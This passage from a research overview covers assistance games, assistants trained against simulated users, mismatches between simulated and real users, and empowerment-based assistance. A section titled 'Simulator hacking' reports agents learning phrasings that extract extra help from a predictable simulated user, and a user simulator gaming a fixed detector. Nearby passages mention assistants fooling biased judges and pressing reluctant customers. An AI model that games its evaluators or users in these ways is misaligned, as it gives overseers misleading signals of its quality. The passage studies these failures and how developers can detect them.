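where Q(a) is the estimated reward from action a, p(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives it, N(a) is how often the search has already tried it and N is the total number of tries. A high c keeps the search close to human habits, and a low c lets the reward dominate. With c = 10, the model built 82% of the house in ten minutes, and with c = 50 it built 65%. The researchers chose c = 30 because it matched people's speed and still predicted their actions well. The constant c thus sets how strongly the model assumes that people pursue their goals efficiently, and the researchers could calibrate it because they knew the goals.

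They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward-based models the worst. The reward-based models build almost perfectly, so an assistant trained only with them is poorly prepared for other builders.

Sixteen people took part in the final test. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the assistance-game assistant, with an assistant trained by supervised finetuning, and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1, the finetuned one 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when someone broke one or two wrong blocks and it then broke the other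 wrong blocks.

The comparison with finetuning is less impressive than the ratings suggest, because the finetuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions from which to learn how an expert helps, after pretraining on 10,000 simulated building sessions. The other assistant had practised extensively with a modelled user and an exact reward. The researchers did not compare it with RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The study shows that a large assistance game can produce an assistant that real people find useful, but not that the same approach would beat RLHF at answering questions.

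### Users who are still learning what they want

Unlike the Minecraft players, who had a blueprint, many people who ask an assistant for help discover what they like only by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the user suggests an option and the assistant decides which one to take. The user then experiences the reward, which the assistant never sees.

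Suppose a user tries a new restaurant on a bad night and goes back to suggesting the old one. An assistant that assumes users know their own tastes will treat each suggestion as evidence that the user prefers the old restaurant and keep booking it. The user never finds out that the new one is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that such a user and assistant can keep choosing the worse option forever. An assistant that models the user as still learning their tastes can occasionally book the new restaurant again, giving the user another chance to judge it.

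They trained assistants for several kinds of simulated user, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Every option gave a reward of either 0 or 1. The table shows how much the assistant changed the user's total reward.

| How the user learns | Assistant has the correct model | Assistant assumes the user already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
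| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five, an assistant trained on the wrong assumption was worse than no assistant. Assuming the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. However, the assistant trained for users who usually pick the option that has worked best so far helped the other three suboptimal learners too, though less than an assistant with the correct model did in each case.

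The user who switches after every failure does badly alone but benefits most from help. Each of the user's suggestions reveals whether the last option succeeded, so the assistant effectively sees the rewards and can use a better strategy. People who decide well are therefore not always the easiest to help, because informative behaviour can matter more. For the same reason, some biased people were easier to learn from than rational ones in the simulations in *Human irrationality*.

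In another version, the assistant could choose an option itself or let the user choose. It learned to try the options on the user's behalf first, then watch which the user preferred, and finally keep choosing the apparent favourite. This is a sensible way to help someone who doesn't yet know what they want, but the user has to tolerate some experiments they didn't ask for. No real people took part, and the simulated users did not object to the experiments.

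### From building games to conversations

Lawrence Chan, the bandit paper's first author, reviewed it in 2026 in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks modelling how people learn about their preferences is important, but suspects that the setting was too simple to be interesting. The paper left open how to use the idea in a practical algorithm. Its experiments trained a neural network against simulated users whose learning rules were known, which avoided having to find out how real people learn. Chan thinks a simple application to real human data would have been more valuable than most of the theorems.

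RLHF is a cruder way to avoid this problem. It needs only a rule for interpreting ratings, not a model of a person acting alongside the assistant. Developers could apply it to large language models years before anyone had solved an assistance game as large as the one in Minecraft.

Assistance games may also describe deployment better than training. A deployed assistant has a real user who can answer its questions and correct it, and the framework is a useful guide to how it should respond. Most of training involves no such user, so the designer has to model one, and any advantage over RLHF depends on how realistic the modelled user is.

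*AssistanceZero* ends by sketching how the approach could nevertheless train language models. The actions would be messages in a conversation, and the hidden goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. A language model, perhaps finetuned on real conversations, would play a user who has one of these tasks. At the end of the conversation, another language model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of which the user cannot see.

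This would reward clarifying questions whenever a task is too complex to explain in one message. It would also reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the simulated user would not change the judge's verdict. This second argument is strongest for hidden tests, because a language model judge can itself be biased toward long or persuasive answers, and the assistant could learn to fool the judge instead. A written task description also assumes that the user knows what they want from the start, which the bandit paper questioned.

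Researchers have since built parts of this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats conversations as assistance games, with users' intentions written in ordinary language. Its assistant uses a fixed human model to decide whether a question is worth asking. The simulated user in the tests differs from the one inside the assistant, so the results give some indication of how well the assistant performs when its model is wrong. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that an assistant and a person play repeatedly. In interface design, Oulasvirta's *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* uses a similar two-agent model to describe recommendation engines and adaptive software.

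A modelled user can easily reward the wrong kind of question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed another part of its hidden goal whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything to add. The assistant soon asked little else, and it learned to ask about specific details only after the researchers trained it with a stricter user.

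## Training against simulated users

The assistant that kept asking whether there was anything to add had learned to get information out of one simulated user, but real people would soon have tired of the question. Simulated conversations are cheap, and a half-trained assistant cannot harm anyone in them, but their value depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real people. Several groups measured that resemblance in 2026.

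### From a hidden intent to an update

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Joseph Suh and colleagues at UC Berkeley, follows a typical procedure. The researchers used a language model to summarise what each person was trying to do in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Each round of training draws one of these intents and gives it to the simulated user, but not to the assistant. The two then talk until the simulated user produces a marker that ends the conversation, or for at most five exchanges, which is enough for 91% of WildChat conversations. Two judge models read the whole conversation and the intent, and each gives the conversation a score from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores. GRPO then updates the assistant by comparing each conversation's reward with the average for its group.

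This setup has the structure of an assistance game. Because the judges know the user's intent, they can reward the assistant for meeting a need that the user expressed badly.

### Why the simulated user is a strong prior

The probability of a conversation is a product over its turns:

P(conversation | intent) = Π_t P_user(u_t | intent, earlier turns) · P_assistant(a_t | earlier turns),

where u_t is the user's message and a_t the assistant's reply. Training changes only the second factor. If the simulated user never gives up halfway, conversations in which someone gives up have a probability of zero, and the assistant will not meet one however long it trains. More conversations with the same simulated user cannot correct this, so it is a strong prior.

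In reinforcement learning terms, the user supplies the transition dynamics, which determine what happens after each action. Suh and colleagues argue that a language model playing a user makes these dynamics nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. One WildChat user asked for a website as a PDF, received instructions, asked the assistant to do it instead, learned that it couldn't, and left.

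In the earlier example, the assistant can either guess which short version of a report the user wants, for an average score of 5, or ask, for a score of 9. If a share q of users leave when asked, which scores 0, asking is worth 9(1 − q) on average and beats guessing only if q is below 44%. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always answers learns to ask. If 60% of real users would leave, it averages 3.6 with them, while guessing would average 5.

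### An experiment that varied only the user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, against different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training algorithm the same. All the simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The simplest was that model instructed to play a user, avoid too much detail and make occasional mistakes. A second version began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and a third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. The last also began with real opening messages, but the researchers had finetuned it on the user's side of about 270,000 WildChat conversations.

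They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that were not in the training data. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and other language models compared it with a checklist of about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the starting assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
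| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model finetuned on real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real opening messages clearly helped. Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error. Training against the finetuned user produced the best assistant, mainly because it did better on open-ended tasks. It satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist in creative writing and 10.2 points more in editing than the assistant trained against the simplest role-player. There was no significant difference in coding or in mathematics, where whether an answer is right doesn't depend on who asked.

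The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person talked to two assistants at once for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so participants showed no clear preference for the trained version. The assistant trained with the finetuned user beat the starting assistant in 58.1% of comparisons (54.3 to 61.8) and the role-player's assistant in 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1). Participants often called the finetuned user's assistant personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary. They described the role-player's assistant as thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

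The finetuned user had its largest advantage on WildBench in writing, so the difference would probably be smaller for a mixture of everyday requests. The assistants were small, and all the conversations were in English. But the experiment isolates the effect of the human model unusually well, because nothing else changed.

Suh and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced the role-player that had personas with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the starting assistant, compared with 61.3% before. With finetuned simulated users, the win rate rose with the size of the user model, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. This is probably because a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas finetuning gives the model human data to fit,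 and a larger model fits that data more closely.

### Testing with a different simulated user

Developers commonly test an assistant with the simulated user that trained it. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with every simulated user, including one that hadn't been used to train any of the assistants and was finetuned on later conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table gives some of the judges' scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

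| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with role-player and personas | Trained with finetuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Finetuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Finetuned user, later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The first and last of the trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player, but they are almost 10 points apart with the unfamiliar user. In a related test, the advantage of training with the finetuned user grew as conversations got longer, but only when the test user was also finetuned. The role-player's follow-up messages were so orderly that later turns were no harder than earlier ones.

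Suh and colleagues suggest that testing across simulators can stand in for testing with people. Such testing ranked the assistants correctly, but it also scored the assistant trained with the role-player 12 points above its starting point with a new simulated user, while people saw no improvement. The scores came from the judges used in training, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. Changing the simulated user doesn't correct for this, so a cross-simulator test also needs new judges.

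### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon, compares 31 user simulators with 451 people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop and a language model normally plays the customer. The people played the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent as the simulators.

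For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of messages that are polite, they measured agreement by

2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) · 100,

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. The score is 100 if the two are equal. The opinion piece *When AI plays the customer*, by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times, gives two of the underlying figures. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a score of 7. Its messages were polite 49% of the time and people's 15.3%, which gives 48. Asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed just those two things, and then was not sure which order was meant. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, finished in three and thanked the agent.

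Zhou and colleagues combined such scores into an index from 0 to 100 that averages six parts: writing style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty, reactions to errors, whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people, and whether the user rates the agent as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulators gave too much information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how human-like people would find the agent by 55% of the rating scale.

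The index was lowest for style, which may matter least, because a simulator can be far too polite and still give a fair estimate of how often the agent completes the task. Once tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rates with the best simulators differed from its rates with people by about 10 percentage points, compared with 8 between two groups of people. With most simulators, though, the agent succeeded more often than with people, and more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators. In a small test, according to Hindustan Times, a persona prompt based on the team's findings lowered a simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

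### Staying on task and sounding natural

UserLM-8B, a model finetuned on WildChat users, seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, since it scored 62.0 on the Carnegie Mellon index, below most of the prompted models. This may be because a τ-bench customer has to convey exact names, dates and conditions, which someone chatting with ChatGPT often doesn't have to do. Suh and colleagues expect their own finetuned user model to have the same difficulty.

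Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured this trade-off on 2,000 tasks from WildChat. They count a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids crude errors such as copying out the instructions, and has user messages that at least one of three detectors classifies as human-written.

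| User | Share of the task conveyed | Conversations that pass as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with instructions to play a user | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Suh and colleagues' finetuned user | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is a user simulator made by finetuning an 8-billion-parameter model on data from real users, then using reinforcement learning to reward it both for conveying the task and for fooling a detector. It performed much better than earlier simulators but still did poorly on complicated tasks. When it had seven requirements to convey, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid.

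Suh and colleagues' finetuned simulated user left out nearly 40% of the task but still trained a better assistant than simulated users that followed their instructions more closely. For open-ended conversation, natural behaviour seems to matter more than completeness. However, a judge who knows the whole task may penalise the assistant for missing a requirement that the simulated user never mentioned. Gul and colleagues evaluated the simulator but not assistants trained with it, so it is not yet clear how much the extra fidelity helps.

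Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, went further by trying to imitate particular individuals. Their simulator reads a person's earlier messages and writes the next one, and a judge model compares it with what the person really wrote. In a test with 360 participants, those shown a real and a simulated chat message picked the simulated one as real 57% of the time. A perfect imitation would have been picked 50% of the time, so the simulator seems to have exaggerated whatever people take as a sign of humanity. Wang and colleagues had seen this in early experiments with the judge and had already capped the reward, so the simulator gained nothing by seeming much more human than the real person. Large assistant models had the opposite problem when they played users, because they were wordy and hedged too much.

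### Customers who don't buy

Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study acted out assigned tasks. Someone told to return an air purifier could not decide to keep it, so the study could not show whether simulators make decisions as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested this with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a match for an adult child. They had held 2,790 conversations with an AI sales agent, and 793 of them had paid.

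At three points in each of 374 conversations, Chen gave a language model the real conversation so far and the customer's profile, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). The simulated messages scored an average of 0.09 higher than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages were rated as resisting, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages were rated as considering, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the model wrote a question about the price when the real customer, a parent, had written "Busy".

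The error depended on what the agent had just done.

| Agent's previous move | Real customers considering | Simulated customers considering | Real customers resisting | Simulated customers resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |

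An agent rewarded for getting customers to consider a purchase would learn from such a simulator that pitches work much better than they do. It would also get too little practice at noticing when someone wants to leave.

Chen tried the obvious remedy of telling the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or uninterested. The average error over all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but simulated buyers were now too reluctant by 0.19, and simulated non-buyers were still too keen by 0.10. The difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed, from 0.304 to 0.285. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers it should do this for.

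That conclusion is too strong, because part of the difference would remain even with a perfect simulator. Suppose half of all customers are about to refuse and half are about to ask the price, and nothing they have said so far distinguishes them. A simulator that refuses half the time describes this population exactly. But compared with individual customers, it is too keen to buy for those who refuse, since they mostly won't buy, and too reluctant for the others. The average error is better evidence, and it was clearly positive until the extra instruction largely removed it.

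The example suggests a simple change to training, in which the designer sets the customer's willingness at the start as part of the hidden intent, so that some customers are reluctant throughout and leave if pressed. Chen suggests a similar approach, in which a separate model of willingness controls how cooperative the simulator is, or alternatively finetuning on data from real customers who left. The study covers one service in one culture, where a parent may prefer to refuse indirectly, and a language model assigned all the labels. The result held when Chen changed the model that played the customer and the model that assigned the labels.

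### Good assistants make poor models of people

Assistant training may be part of the problem. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They measured how much probability language models gave to each person's actual response, and compared base models with the assistants, reasoning models and vision models that developers made from them.

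Base models predicted people better than assistants and reasoning models did in almost every comparison. The differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have been growing. In the Qwen family, the gap between base model and assistant was 0.02 in version 2, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. Base models improved over the same period. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human errors and rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

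An assistant's most likely answer matched people's less often than a base model's did. The simpler explanation, that assistants are more predictable and so miss the noise in human behaviour, would not account for this difference.

Giving the models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and +0.02. This fits the small benefit of personas in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Personas can add variety to a group of simulated users without making any of them predict a particular person better.

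Finetuning can reverse the damage. Centaur, a language model finetuned on data from psychology experiments, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than before finetuning, even on new kinds of task. Choosing between gambles in an experiment differs from talking to an assistant, so these results don't directly measure how well models simulate users, but they help explain why newer and larger assistants were no better at it. Similarly, in the Minecraft experiments, the human models that predicted people worst also produced the worst assistants.

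### Simulated users that rate the assistant

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Tarek Naous and colleagues had the simulated user supply the reward instead of a separate judge. Before each message, their simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. People often notice that an answer is incomplete and just rephrase the request, so their messages do not always show how satisfied they are.

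WildChat contains no such private assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro generated them by guessing from each conversation what the user thought. It labelled 14% of the reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. Naous and colleagues then tested whether ratings learned from these guesses resemble real ones, using 909 other conversations that people had rated. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.40, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user. The advantage was smaller with a 27-billion-parameter model, at 0.38 against 0.34.

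They then trained a small assistant in five ways.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | WildBench checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing model | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing model | The simulated user | 40.5% |
| Finetuned on users' messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Finetuned on messages and assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
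| Finetuned on messages and assessments | The simulated user | 41.4% |

The clearest gain is that training without a separate judge took less than half the computation. The differences in quality are about the size of the variation between repeated runs of the same model. They are also much smaller than the differences Suh and colleagues found, perhaps because both the simulators and the assistant were smaller. When the simulated user also sets the reward, training has no separate judge to correct the assistant if it finds a way of writing that the simulator overrates.

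### Simulator hacking

An assistant can also exploit a simulated user when the reward is exact. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out customer-service tasks in a database. They computed the reward by comparing the database's final state with the correct one, so a persuasive but useless conversation earned no reward.

Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, and changed only the user's temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. If a model gives one continuation a 60% chance and another 40% at a temperature of 1, it will pick the first about 98% of the time at 0.1. The low-temperature user therefore reacted to the same situation in nearly the same way every time.

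The agent trained with this predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. The researchers also tested both agents with a user played by GPT-4.1, which neither had trained with. On retail tasks, the first agent's score with the new user peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with its training user stayed high. The agent trained at a temperature of 1 earned lower rewards in training, but its score with the new user held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

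Zeng, Lu and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learns phrases that reliably draw extra hints or favourable replies from one model. The database check cannot prevent this, because the agent does complete the task, but with help that another user would not give. A higher temperature makes the simulated user's wording less predictable, but it does not make a polite and patient user rude or impatient. For more variety, the researchers recommend using several models as users and adding interruptions, mistakes and personas.

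The same thing can happen while a designer is building the simulator. Gul and colleagues first rewarded their simulated user for fooling a fixed detector. Within 75 steps, it learned to do so by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed as human in the final tests, compared with 42.0% when they left out the naturalness reward. Retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations solved most of the problem.

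A simulated user that starts out realistic can become less so as the assistant is trained. A simulated user finetuned on WildChat has learned how people respond to ChatGPT. As the assistant changes, its conversations become unlike those in the data, so the simulated user has to guess how a person would respond, and reinforcement learning may favour replies that exploit its wrong guesses. Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. This limits how far errors can accumulate, but it also makes it harder for the assistant to learn habits whose benefits appear late in a conversation, such as asking a question early on. Another remedy is to periodically collect conversations between people and the current assistant and retrain the simulated user on them.

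### Checks for a developer

The easiest check is to keep some simulated users out of training and test the assistant with them at regular intervals. They should come from a different model family, and at least one should be finetuned on data from real people. The judges should also be new. If the training reward keeps rising while the score with these users falls, as in the low-temperature run, the assistant is fitting to the simulated users it trains with, and an earlier version is probably better.

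A developer can also compare simple statistics of simulated and real users. The first two rows below come from the customer-service tasks and describe GPT-4o. The others come from Gul and colleagues' analysis of WildChat tasks.

| Statistic | Real users | Simulated users with instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29% | 1% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49% |
| Share of the task in the first message | 56% | 70–77% |
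| Words per requirement conveyed | 34 | 77–190 |
| Messages that only repeat earlier information | 33% | 36–57% |

The right values depend on the product, so logs from the same service are a better standard than these figures. Real users vary in message length and number of turns, so the spread matters as well as the average. The simulator that fooled the fixed detector had converged on a narrow range of both.

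Averages can also hide the users who refuse or leave. Tallam recommends comparing simulated and real users separately for completed and abandoned tasks, and including dropped calls and chats that ended after one turn, which many logs omit. Developers can also usefully compare reactions, such as how often simulated and real users give up after being asked for the same information twice. To test the assistant itself, a developer can add simulated users who secretly intend to decline, and count how often the assistant keeps pressing them. Developers still need to search separately for harmful behaviour, since an assistant can treat most users well and manipulate a vulnerable few.

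Developers still need a trial with people, but it can be small. If every judgement were independent, a trial with 100 comparisons between two assistants would have an uncertainty of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, too much to detect a true preference of 58%. A trial with about 300 would detect it four times out of five. Judgements by the same person tend to agree, so a real trial needs more comparisons. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people and 450 judgements for each pair of assistants. By testing several pairs, a developer can also check whether simulated users prefer the same assistants as people do. If so, the simulated users can help the developer choose between later versions of the assistant, even when the success rates they predict are too high.

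## Deciding how strong an assumption to impose

If a trial with people shows that a model of human cognition is wrong, the designer has to choose another one. The main decision is how much to assume about people before training starts. Strong assumptions need little data but are hard to correct if they are false. The options below are ordered from the strongest assumptions to the weakest.

| Option | Data needed | Typical mistake | Prefer it when |
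|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, such as Bradley-Terry with β = 1 | Ordinary comparisons | Treats a shared bias as a preference | Raters can check the answers, so most errors are random |
| Formula with fitted parameters | Comparisons, plus some tasks with known rewards | Fits the wrong kind of error | The designer knows the type of error but not its size |
| Model learned from behaviour | Many records of real people, some with known goals | Fails on people and situations missing from the records | The product already has users and logs |
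| Set of models | Enough evidence to say which models are plausible | Too cautious if the set is large, fragile if it is small | Users differ, and failing some of them is costly |
| No inferred reward | Records of what people do | Values options that the person does not want | Goals vary too much to infer, and the user stays in control |

### Choosing between a formula and a learned model

A weaker assumption is not always safer. Even a model learned from behaviour needs some known goals or another assumption, because of the impossibility result. A poor formula can also be worse than none, as Chan and colleagues found when they treated biased people as noisily rational. A designer who suspects a large bias in some ratings but can't say what kind may do best to leave those ratings out.

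A designer who is unsure which model of the human to use should lean towards one that supports weaker conclusions, because wrong guesses in that direction do less harm. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) studies robots that misjudge what a person was able to do. Suppose someone steers a robot arm with a clumsy joystick and spills some water. A robot that overestimates their control may infer that they didn't mind the spill, and in the worst case it learns the wrong reward. A robot that treats the spill as unavoidable at worst learns nothing. Milli and Dragan's proof also supports the weaker model, since their more robust robot infers less from each action.

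*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) recommends an assumption that falls between a fitted formula and a learned model. The assumption, called resource rationality, is that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. For example, a rater with two long answers and half a minute will skim. The paper suggests that this assumption may avoid the impossibility result, presumably because someone who reliably does what they want least is not using their resources sensibly. The designer fixes the principle and estimates how reluctant people are to spend effort. The resulting model predicts more errors on long answers and treats choices made after longer thought as better evidence. But while more time would help a rater who skims, it would not help one who has no way to find out whether two medicines interact.

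### Preparing for several kinds of user

In the earlier example of shortening a report, asking which version the user wants averages 9 with users who always answer and 3.6 with users who leave 60% of the time. Guessing averages 5 with both. Suppose the designer thinks both kinds of user are plausible.

If both kinds are equally common, asking has the higher average, 6.3, but guessing has the better worst case. An assistant that can tell the two apart from their earlier messages does better than either, because it can ask one kind and guess for the other, scoring 9 and 5. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) tested this idea in simulation. Agents that inferred a person's type and adapted to it had significantly better worst-case results than three simpler baselines. The agents inferred types poorly when different types behaved identically, but this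 does no harm if those types also need the same help.

The choice of user models matters as much as the method. If the designer includes users who always leave when asked a question, an assistant that is trained for the worst case and can't tell users apart will never ask one. To help decide which behaviour to include, *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) searches for human policies that make an assistant fail, while limiting how far they depart from the assumed one. A failure that needs only a small departure is likely to happen with real users, but preventing one that needs bizarre behaviour may not be worth the loss of performance elsewhere.

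A less demanding check is to train with one model and test with the others. *AssistanceZero* used this check to select piKL. A single rich model can sometimes replace a set of models, since Lang and Forré showed that a complete belief model only has to cover the true belief model.

### Helping people without inferring what they want

An assistant could avoid inferring a reward and instead try to give the user more influence over what happens. Researchers call this influence empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues originally defined it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's next n actions could carry about the situation n steps later. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does:

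𝓔 = E[Σ_t γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)],

where

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[log(P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s))].

Here a is the person's action, s is the current situation, s⁺ is the situation a random number of steps later, and γ is the discount factor. The ratio is large when knowing the person's action makes the later situation much easier to predict.

Suppose a user faces four doors to different rooms and is equally likely to take each one. The choice carries 2 bits of information about where the user ends up. If boxes block two of the doors, it carries only 1 bit, so an assistant that removes the boxes doubles the user's empowerment. Now suppose all four doors are open, but the user wants one room and takes that door 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. Effective empowerment, the newer measure, is then only 0.24 bits, so it rates a user who knows what they want as having less influence than one who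 chooses at random. The original definition still gives 2 bits.

The method estimates the ratio with two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that ignores it. The difference between them is the assistant's reward. The researchers first tested the method in a grid where a simulated person walked to a goal and the assistant could move blocks. With two blocks, the method eventually matched AvE, an earlier empowerment method. In harder versions with up to ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than random movement.

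They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated cook was a policy trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

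Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen. But reward inference was about as good as random movement in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the experiment doesn't show that empowerment would beat a good method of inferring rewards.

The paper describes its objective as free of a human model, but assumptions about people remain. The assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error alongside that person. No real people took part, so the imitation policy supplied the behaviour. A human model also appears in the proof that empowerment is useful:

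√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J,

where J is the person's average reward and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof requires γ close to 1 and a noisily rational person whose possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. Real goals are not spread like this, since hardly anyone wants to burn the soup.

People also choose to give up options. The researchers give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might discourage them from having the child.

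### Stopping where the user has a decision to make

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code-completion assistants, which often start well but then commit the programmer to an unwanted design. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a choice to make.

It takes an existing program, picks a point in it, and finds the largest number of tokens i for which

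−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η.

The assistant learns to suggest exactly those tokens. A language model estimates each token's probability, and η sets how much uncertainty to allow. With η = 0.32, the whole suggestion must have a probability above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.40, the first three have a combined probability of 90% and all four only 36%, so the suggestion stops after three.

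The link to empowerment is that a token can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token),

where H is entropy, the average of −log₂ P. By writing predictable tokens, the assistant therefore takes little influence from the programmer. The reverse does not hold. The name of a variable can be hard to predict and matter very little, yet the assistant would stop and wait for it.

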